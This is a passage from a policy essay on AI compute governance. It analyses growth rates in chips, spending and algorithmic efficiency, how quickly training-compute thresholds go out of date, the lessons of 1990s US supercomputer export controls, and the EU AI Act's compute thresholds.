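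His claim that China can make the chips itself is weaker. He told Patel that Huawei had shipped millions of chips and that cheap electricity makes up for their lower quality, since a Chinese company can use more of them. Patel answered that one of Huawei's chips has between a third and a half of the H200's performance, and that Chinese founders complain of a shortage. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is a tiny fraction of the American total, which also weakens Huang's claim. He may still be right in the longer run. His main worry is commercial, because if Chinese developers get used to Huawei's chips, the rest of the world may follow them.

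Patel eventually made the comparison more carefully, saying that compute "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind." That is close to the centrifuge comparison in Sastry and colleagues' footnote, and it changes how the H200 decision looks. China already has plenty of chips, can make inferior ones, and has many peaceful uses for more. A single shipment would not give it anything like a finished weapon. A supplier could still reasonably refuse to sell, as it could with centrifuges, because each additional centrifuge shortens the breakout time.

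Amodei's practical argument also works without the North Korea comparison. Finviz reported that he told Axios the United States is years ahead in chips and that cutting off China's supply would provide "the time and the buffer" to deal with the dangers of AI. Huang prefers to deal with them through talks with China and its researchers while American companies keep selling. Whether Amodei's buffer would be worth the lost sales depends on how long it would last.

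## How fast hardware, spending and algorithms change the quantity to be governed

How long a lead in compute lasts depends on how fast compute grows. The usual reference point is Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which is 2.8-fold growth in three years. The compute used to train leading models has been growing about 125-fold every three years, so a regulator who relies only on Moore's law will greatly underestimate that growth.

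People use "hardware doubling" for at least six different quantities. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, has recent figures for several of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers the largest clusters, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares algorithms with Moore's law. The main recent estimates of algorithmic efficiency come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI.

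| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Uncertainty | How it was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density (Moore's law) | 1.4× | 2 years | A convention, so no range | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses the conventional 32-fold gain per decade |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 1.36–1.66× | Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by their cost, 2023–2025 |
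| Performance of the largest clusters | 2.5× up to March 2025; 3.3× for single sites since August 2024 | 9 months; 7 months | 2.3–5.1× for single sites | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* tracks 16-bit speed; Epoch AI estimated each record-holding site from satellite images, permits and company statements |
| Installed stock | 3× in 2025; new chips sold per quarter, 2.5× since 2024 | 9 months for sales | 2.7–4.1× for an earlier estimate of 3.3× | Epoch AI inferred sales from company accounts and analysts' reports |
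| Training compute of leading models | 5× | 5.2 months | 4–6× | Epoch AI fitted a trend to leading language models since 2020 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6×; 16–60× for catching up | 4.6 months; 2–3 months | 1–50×; 2–200× | Ho and colleagues and MIRI compared benchmark scores with training compute |

### Spending has grown faster than chips have improved

Developers can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about a quarter of this growth and extra spending for the rest.

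A company that cannot buy next year's chips can compensate by spending about 50% more on this year's, if it can get enough of them and the electricity to run them. Export controls that limit only the quality of chips do not prevent this.

Chips also improve in jumps. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. If officials raised a limit on chip speed by the average rate every year, it would be too loose just before a new generation appeared and too strict just after.

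Growth in chips' listed speed can understate growth in the AI work they can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit FLOP/s had grown 2.6-fold.

World computing capacity is still growing quickly, but more slowly than a few years ago. The earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year came from a line that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly chip sales since 2022, which included the rush after ChatGPT. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth in total capacity slows later than growth in sales because the total includes several years of sales. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about three times the total a year earlier. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the total will reach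 about 54 million by the end of the year, 2.7 times the 2025 total.

The narrow range for training compute may understate the uncertainty, because developers have become secretive. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the trend has held since, the largest runs must now be several times bigger.

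### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

Newer models reach old results with less compute, but it is hard to measure how much less, because there is no natural unit of ability. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and worked out a single capability score for each model. They then assumed this relationship:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute, k determines how much the score rises with more compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same score with less compute, by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

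Estimating k required models built in the same way but at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. Their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual saving was e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a lot. The first Llama family gives a fivefold saving, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it, so their range runs from 1 to 50 times. For only the models with the best algorithms at each date, their central estimate rises to ninefold.

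A MIRI analysis examined how quickly other developers catch up with a level of capability that someone has already reached. For each level, the author drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed falls about 60-fold a year, while the median implies 16-fold. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year.

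Critics of this estimate replied that later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and that test questions increasingly end up in training data, both of which suggest that the true rate is lower. Reasoning models also complicate the comparison, because they use more compute to answer and may need less for training. This matters less to a government worried about misuse, since a model that takes longer to give dangerous help still gives it.

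The sixfold estimate may be too low for developers who are trying to catch up. They have strong reason to use distillation, but Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn partly from the output of stronger ones. MIRI cites an older estimate of threefold a year for the main phase of training, based on models from 2012 to 2023. That is close to the halving every eight months that RAND uses.

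*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes an assumption behind all these estimates, that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. An earlier study had found a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, but for training runs of 10^16 FLOP the gain might be only 20-fold, less than Moore's law would give. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer that language models use today. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. If a few such changes cause most of the progress, the compute needed for a capability could stay level for years and then drop suddenly.

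Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. A sixfold gain per year is a reasonable central guess for now, but a rule that works only at that rate could easily fail if the estimate is wrong or the rate changes.

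### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and lawmakers set a threshold at 10^25 to leave a margin. If required compute falls by a factor *a* each year, it will be 10^26 ÷ *a*^*t* after *t* years. It reaches the threshold when *a*^*t* = 10, so the threshold's lifetime is:

*t* = ln 10 / ln *a*

| Annual fall in required compute | Lifetime with a tenfold margin |
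|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years |
| 20× | 0.8 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years |

A hundredfold margin lasts twice as long as a tenfold one, or 2.6 years at a sixfold rate a year. But it would put the threshold at 10^24 FLOP and cover many more harmless models. Without any margin, developers could reproduce the capability below the threshold almost immediately.

The same formula applies to a threshold meant to cover only the leading models. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the largest training run becomes ten times as large in ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4, years. Smaller developers' models then start to exceed the threshold.

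### Should the threshold rise or fall?

A threshold meant to catch only the leading models has to rise with training compute, while one meant to catch a fixed dangerous capability has to fall as algorithms improve. The table starts both from 10^26 FLOP, which the largest runs have probably already passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The last column shows how many H100s are needed to finish the third-year run in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A run at the starting threshold would need 32,500 in every row.

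| What the threshold follows | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | H100s needed in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, growing 5× a year | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 4.1 million |
| Fixed capability, falling 3× a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| Fixed capability, falling 6× a year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |
| Fixed capability, falling 20× a year | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |
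| Fixed capability, falling 60× a year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1, for two weeks |

If lawmakers leave the threshold at 10^26 for three years, it will be 125 times too low to single out the leaders. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the threshold will also be 216 times too high to catch the original capability. Raising or lowering it can't fix both errors. American officials in the 1990s had an easier task because they mostly had to decide how far to raise their limits on supercomputer exports.

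The result in the 60-fold row is hard to believe. It would mean that one person with one H100 could match a leading model in two weeks, using only about five times the compute used for AlphaFold, a specialised model for predicting protein shapes. MIRI's estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and doesn't imply that such a rate could last another three years.

Even the rate in the sixfold row is a serious problem for regulators. At the 2025 price of $26,000 a chip, the H100s needed would cost about $850 million at the start and $4 million three years later. Improvements in chip performance per dollar would reduce the later figure to roughly $1.2 million. If the threshold were lowered to keep covering the same capability, it would apply to companies and universities that own 19 ordinary eight-chip servers, and a government would struggle to inspect them all.

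Raising the threshold is much easier to administer, because there are only a few leading developers. But a capability that governments once considered dangerous enough to regulate soon becomes available to developers outside the rules. Whether that is acceptable depends on what governments do while only a few companies have the capability.

### Wider access and a longer reach

Pilz, Heim and Brown's model of how AI capabilities spread explains why both thresholds have a purpose. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buy a certain number of operations, and these produce a model with performance *p*. With *f_h* standing for hardware price-performance and *f_a* for algorithmic efficiency, they write:

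*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*))

Over time, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance achievable with a given investment also rises, which lets the richest developers do things that nobody could do before. They call this the performance effect.

Suppose a capability first costs $1 billion to train. If the compute required falls sixfold a year and chips deliver 49% more per dollar each year, the cost falls almost ninefold a year. A company with $10 million can afford the capability after 2.1 years, and a small research group with $100,000 can afford it after 4.2 years. But by the time the company can afford it, the original developer can spend $1 billion on training that would have cost $100 billion at the start. If the compute required falls only threefold a year, the delays are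 3.1 and 6.2 years.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Using finished models has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should watch the companies that invest most in compute most closely, because new dangers will usually appear there first. Those companies can test for a dangerous capability, warn others and use their stronger models to build defences before it spreads. This is a good argument for a threshold that rises with the compute used by leading models, but a specialised model with uses in biology could be dangerous far below any such threshold. AlphaFold needed only about 10^20 FLOP.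 Defence may also be harder than attack in some fields. For example, a better protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

Leaders do not always stay ahead. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending improves them almost not at all. Where performance has such a ceiling, efficiency gains still let more developers reach a given level (the access effect), but they do less and less to raise the leaders' performance (the performance effect). General ability shows no sign of a ceiling yet, but the lead is short. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models scored within about 0.2 points of each other. The best score on their scale rises 0.55 points a year, so that gap represents about four months of progress.

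The model also initially assumes that everyone's budget stays the same. Large developers have increased theirs much faster than others, which widens the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI went from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Published weights narrow the gap because people can use them without paying for training. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, well short of the two years that the $10 million company had to wait in the example.

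### What could slow the growth

Electricity is the most visible limit on the largest clusters. Their power needs have doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, while performance per watt has improved only 1.34-fold a year. In March 2025 the leading cluster, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts and had hardware worth around $7 billion. If the trends continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and cost $200 billion.

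No industrial site today uses that much power. Developers could instead spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI says this is uncommon but that developers have shown it can work below the largest scale.

The largest sites have so far grown faster than the older trend of 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest site would have gone from the 200,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus in February 2025 to just under a million by November 2026. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million. If all of it were used for one training run at 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days, compared with 29 days for the 100,000 chips of the original Colossus in September 2024.

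Memory has improved much more slowly than processors. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. At these rates, speed grows 4.3-fold in three years and bandwidth only 1.9-fold, so processors spend more time waiting for data unless engineers find ways around the gap. Memory also limits how many chips can be made. Epoch AI found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than of the processors themselves, held back AI chip production in 2025.

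Money may run short before chips do. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from there, a leading training run would cost about $4.3 billion in 2026 and $184 billion in 2029, more than a quarter of what five American technology companies planned to invest in total in 2026. Companies can borrow and sell shares for a while, but investors would need to see enormous revenue before they funded the next few increases.

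Growth is already showing some signs of slowing. Chip sales are growing at less than half the 2023 rate, and in June Epoch AI expected no site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a new project can't quickly fill that gap.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares 4.8-fold annual growth in training compute with 3.2-fold growth for runs of a fixed length. The difference comes from developers training for longer, but few would want to train for much more than a year because better chips and algorithms would appear in the meantime.

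The evidence against a lasting slowdown is also fairly strong. Epoch AI says any further fall in the growth of chip sales since 2024 is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. It also estimates that the combined computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, although the number of chips rose by only about 65%. Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would bring the largest sites back to their earlier trend.

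The world's supply of chips would allow several more years of rapid growth in training compute. Grok 4's training run would occupy about 160,000 H100s for 90 days, less than 1% of the computing capacity sold through 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, and a single run would need every chip in the world after about seven years.

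If growth in training compute slowed to 3.2-fold a year, the largest training run would take two years to grow tenfold instead of 1.4. That would give regulators a little longer before a threshold for leading models went out of date. It would do little to extend the life of a threshold aimed at a fixed capability, which goes out of date as algorithms improve, unless developers with fewer chips also ran fewer of the experiments that lead to those improvements.

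## The supercomputer export controls of the 1990s: a rule that had to chase the hardware

American officials have already tried to enforce a numerical limit on computing speed while speeds kept doubling. In 1992 the Commerce Department required an export licence for any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ten years later the limit for China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS. The main aim was to keep fast computers from weapons designers in rival countries, especially designers of nuclear weapons.

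MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. A fixed formula determined each computer's rating, mostly from the clock speed of its processors, and each extra processor added slightly less than the first. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gives figures for the Pentium III Xeon. One 550-megahertz processor had a rating of 1,283 MTOPS and each further one added 1,100, so a computer with eight had a rating of 8,983. A rating of 190,000 MTOPS equals 1.9 × 10^11 operations per second. An H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers is about 5,000 times that, although the two measures count operations differently.

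### Four tiers of countries

Until 1994 the Western allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris that could stop a member from selling sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. CoCom dissolved after the Cold War, partly because its members disagreed about which countries to restrict, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is voluntary. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods and tell each other about some of their sales. But each member makes its own export decisions and may sell a product that another has just refused to.

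In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Licence requirement in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | South Korea, South-East Asia, Latin America, most of Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users, above 7,000 for everyone else |
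| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | Almost no exports allowed |

By 1998 a sale to a tier 3 country went like this:

1. The exporter worked out the computer's rating and checked who would use it and for what.
2. If the rating was above the limit for that kind of user, the exporter applied to the Commerce Department for a licence.
3. If the user was a civilian and the rating was between 2,000 and 7,000, the exporter only had to notify the department. Officials then had ten days to object, and an objection from any of the four departments involved meant that the exporter needed a licence after all.
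4. The exporter recorded the date of shipment, the user's name and address, and any dealers in between.
5. American officials visited the buyer to check that the computer was there.

Congress added the notifications and made the visits compulsory in November 1997. Before that, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that they often lacked the information to do so in China. The number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

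### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The government revised its limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002, by the count in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Buyers it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Nearly all foreign buyers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Nearly all foreign buyers |
| January 1996 | 2,000 / 7,000 | Military / civilian users in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 / 12,300 | Military / civilian users in tier 3 |
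| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian users in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All users in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All users in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All users in tier 3 |

For civilian users in tier 3, the limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000 in 72 months. That is a factor of 27.1, or 4.76 doublings, so the doubling time was:

72 ÷ 4.76 ≈ 15 months

For military users, who started at 2,000, it was 11 months.

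Other comparisons across the table can mislead. GAO described a nearly thousandfold increase in eight years, but the 195 limit applied to almost every country and the 190,000 limit only to tier 3. At a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), Senator Fred Thompson complained of a more than 40-fold increase in 12 months. He was comparing the military limit of early January 2000 with the single limit that covered both military and civilian users a year later. The limit for civilian users rose about sevenfold over the same year.

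The 15-month average includes a long pause, when the civilian limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years. The limit then rose 27-fold in 30 months, doubling roughly every six months. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told the Senate in 1998 that processor performance doubled every 18 months. The limit rose faster than that because officials also began to account for more processors in each machine.

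From 1999, officials usually set the limit just above the rating of the next computer that manufacturers expected to sell in large numbers. The July 1999 limits of 6,500 and 12,300 were just above the ratings of 6,250 and 12,251 expected for computers with four and eight Pentium processors, which were due a year later. The 28,000 limit allowed an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000. The last two limits allowed computers with 32 processors, first Pentium IIIs and then Intel's new Itaniums.

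### Stanford, Sarov and the Cox Committee

The 1996 limits relied heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study concluded in 1995 that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available to control, and that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. It argued that manufacturers lose track of their machines about two years after launch, when the first buyers replace and resell them.

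In its 1998 report, GAO objected that the study had no data to support these conclusions. The study also did not assess what China or Russia could do with faster computers, although the government had asked for this. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 if computers twice as fast were already beyond control.

At a September 1998 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), Reinsch answered that the market had turned out as the study predicted, and he called this the best evidence anyone could ask for. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering computers above 2,000 MTOPS. He had also brought a new IBM chip, smaller than his fingernail, that would exceed 2,000 MTOPS by itself.

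Congress was more worried about where the computers were going. Russia had obtained 16 IBM computers (17 by GAO's count) for its nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov, after the United States refused several requests to export computers for nuclear work. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty over the sale in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The sale was already illegal, so a better-timed limit would not have prevented it. After two years of talks, Russia agreed to move the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In China, American officials traced a Sun Microsystems computer to a military research institute in Changsha, and it was returned to the United States in 1997.

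Congress passed the defence act for 1998 in November 1997 in response to such cases. Besides the notifications and visits, it required the president to justify any higher notification level in a report to Congress. The report had to cover whether comparable computers were available from other countries, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect American security. The new level could take effect only 180 days after the report.

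In 1998 the House of Representatives also set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate technology transfers to China. The committee reported in May 1999 that Chinese organisations had used American computers for military purposes and had linked slower ones together to get more power. It recommended stricter checks on how China used the machines. Less than two months later, President Clinton announced higher limits, citing the "extraordinarily rapid rate of technological change" (Clinton, 1999, *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*).

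### The six-month wait

Each time a new notification level took effect, the administration was about to replace it or had already announced its successor:

| Notification level (MTOPS) | Announced | In force | Next level announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | July 1999 | 23 January 2000 | 9 days later |
| 12,500 | 1 February 2000 | 14 August 2000 | 16 days later |
| 28,000 | 30 August 2000 | 26 February 2001 | 47 days earlier |

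In October 1999, computer makers could already buy single processors from AMD and Motorola rated at 2,130 and 2,469. For the next three months, an American company had to notify the government before selling a Chinese business a computer with just one of these chips, as if it were exporting a supercomputer.

In October 2000, Congress shortened the wait from six months to 60 days, though the administration had wanted 30. If hardware performance doubles every 15 months, it improves by about 32% in six months and by 10% in 60 days. The training compute of leading AI models now grows fivefold a year, so it would increase 2.2-fold in six months and by 30% in 60 days.

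A shorter wait helped, but it could not fix a limit that applied to one computer at a time.

### Clusters, desktops and unfinished inspections

By the late 1990s, laboratories and universities were building fast systems by connecting ordinary personal computers. Each computer could be exported without a licence, and the buyer could connect them after delivery. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The civilian limit for tier 3 was then 7,000. Officials raised it to 28,000 in August 2000, but such a cluster was still two and a half times as fast as the limit for a single machine.

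GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) therefore called the whole system ineffective. It found clusters in tier 3 countries too, including at a computing centre in India that the Commerce Department had put on its list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes. The MTOPS measure also ignored how fast a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors, and government and industry experts had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

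Clusters were easier to build than to run, though. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that operators of a home-made cluster had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines by hand because they lacked the software a manufacturer would supply. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. Raising the limits therefore gave China and Russia access to high-performance computers that they had found difficult to make themselves.

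Ordinary computers also exceeded the old limits. In 1998 the average desktop was faster than the 195 MTOPS machines that had needed a licence five years earlier. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktops were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the rules in force until July 1999, many of them would have needed a licence for sale to any buyer in China.

Inspectors could not keep up with the number of machines. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the US government approved 4,092 computers for export to tier 3 countries, 1,924 of them to China. In the three calendar years before GAO's 1998 report, embassy staff visited 20 computers. China allowed no visits until 1998, and after that its government decided when they took place. By January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to fall under the controls.

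The visits also revealed little about how the computers were used. An inspector could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but finding out what it had been used for would have required an expert and access to its internal data. Scientists at American nuclear laboratories said that a user could easily hide what the computer had been used for.

### Futile controls or poor decisions?

In January 2001, ten days before leaving office, the Clinton administration gave up on the idea of controlling computer hardware, announcing that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures" for clusters and faster processors. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001), the fact sheet for the announcement, says the administration would have preferred to lift most of the controls, but the 1998 act required it to keep an MTOPS limit for tier 3. The administration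 asked Congress to repeal that requirement. Two and a half years earlier, Reinsch had told the Senate that the government could still control the fastest machines.

Officials wanted to protect military software instead. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), a reporter asked whether software wouldn't cross borders much more easily than computers. Rudy de Leon, the deputy defence secretary, replied that the important programs were highly specialised and needed skilled users, and that most relied on classified data. Those are good reasons to guard the software, but they don't show that hardware controls were useless.

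The computer industry also argued that it needed exports to keep making the advanced machines that the American armed forces used. Exports brought in about half of its revenue. Senator Thompson pointed out that tier 3 countries accounted for less than 10% of foreign sales. By the industry's logic, he said, the United States had to "jeopardize its national security in order to improve its national security." Reinsch agreed that the share was small but noted that tier 3 included India and China, which were growing quickly.

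GAO had called the system ineffective, but it also thought the administration was raising the limits without good reason. The president's August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 known American military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit. It did not mention that clusters had already passed that limit, a fact that would have revealed how weak the controls were. It also did not assess what Russian or Chinese access to such computers would mean for American security.

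The increase to 190,000 MTOPS under President George W. Bush was harder to defend. The administration said that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Itanium processors, but when GAO contacted them in 2002, only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it and had not done its own study of foreign supply. In 2001 it received just 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15.

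Foreign competition was also weaker than the industry suggested. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of this kind to China, Russia or India in 2001. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000 when the United States raised its own to 190,000 without their agreement. American companies could therefore sell much faster machines without a licence than their rivals could.

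Both sides were right about part of the period. In 1999 and 2000 the limits were too low to restrict much, because anyone with enough personal computers and time could exceed them. The new limit in 2002 was higher than what the market offered, so export controls could still have restricted some computers.

The bigger problem was that officials did not know which computers would make a difference to a foreign weapons programme. Reinsch told senators that American engineers had designed the tanks, aircraft and missiles then in service on machines below 1,000 MTOPS, and that test data and experience mattered more than computer speed. But in 2001 the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons concluded that Chinese designers could make significant use of computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more. The Stanford researchers had asked the government how foreign organisations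 used fast computers, but received few answers. So officials had to base the limits on which computers were easy to buy, and they got most of their information about that from the companies that wanted higher limits.

### A new unit in 2006

In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements of the 1998 act, but support for MTOPS as the measure was declining. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to replace it with "adjusted peak performance", which counts additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. It is expressed in weighted teraflops, each equal to a trillion such operations per second after an adjustment. The United States adopted the new measure on 24 April 2006 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Industry and Security Bureau April 24, 2006*, 2006).

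Critics had warned that this would only replace one measure of speed with another. The president still had to justify the new limit to Congress, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that his report again did not fully address the three required questions.

### Why AI chips are easier to control

Reinsch said in 1998 that China needed only "four or five, or maybe ten" computers for many of its weapons projects. It did not need its own computer industry, and a few machines are easy to smuggle. Training a leading AI model takes far more hardware. The 32 Pentium IIIs that reached the 85,000 limit would fit in a small room, but a developer with the same number of H100s would need about 250 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Smugglers have moved many AI chips into China, but they have to keep doing so on a large scale.

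AI chips also have fewer suppliers than the processors of the 1990s did. Factories around the world made those processors by the millions for offices and homes, so the United States could not have restricted them without hurting ordinary customers. In January 2003 it lifted most controls on general-purpose processors, except for military users and a few embargoed countries. The best AI chips, by contrast, come almost entirely from TSMC, with memory from three companies, and are too expensive for most people to own.

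Buyers could get around the old controls by linking less powerful machines together. Current American rules rate each AI chip by its total processing performance, so splitting an order among many small servers does not avoid them. Networking equipment may also be easier to control now. In 2000 the computer industry told the General Accounting Office that the government could restrict only some of the most advanced networking equipment, because the designs were proprietary and customers depended on the makers for support. Large AI clusters need roughly that kind of equipment, whereas clusters in the 1990s often used off-the-shelf parts.

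These advantages matter less when a company only wants to run a finished model, because it needs few chips, a number much closer to the ten computers Reinsch thought he could not stop.

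## Training-compute thresholds in law and how companies comply with them

AI laws in Europe and the United States set thresholds for the total computation used to train a model, however many machines take part. The supercomputer controls instead limited the speed of a single machine. The AI threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union (EU) and 10^26 in the main American laws. Developers may cross it, but they then have extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.

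### Complying with the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. A hundred H100s could do that much computation in about a month. Developers must document such a model, tell companies that build on it what it can do, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

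Above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could harm health, safety, rights or society on a large scale. The developer then goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the model's training compute.
2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice must give the estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.
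3. It can argue in the notice that the model is less capable than the presumption implies, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason.
4. Unless the Commission agrees, it must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware from intruders.

Disputing the presumption does not delay the extra duties. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end when the developer hears of the decision. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

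The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house doesn't guarantee an exemption either. The Commission's guidelines cover internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights.

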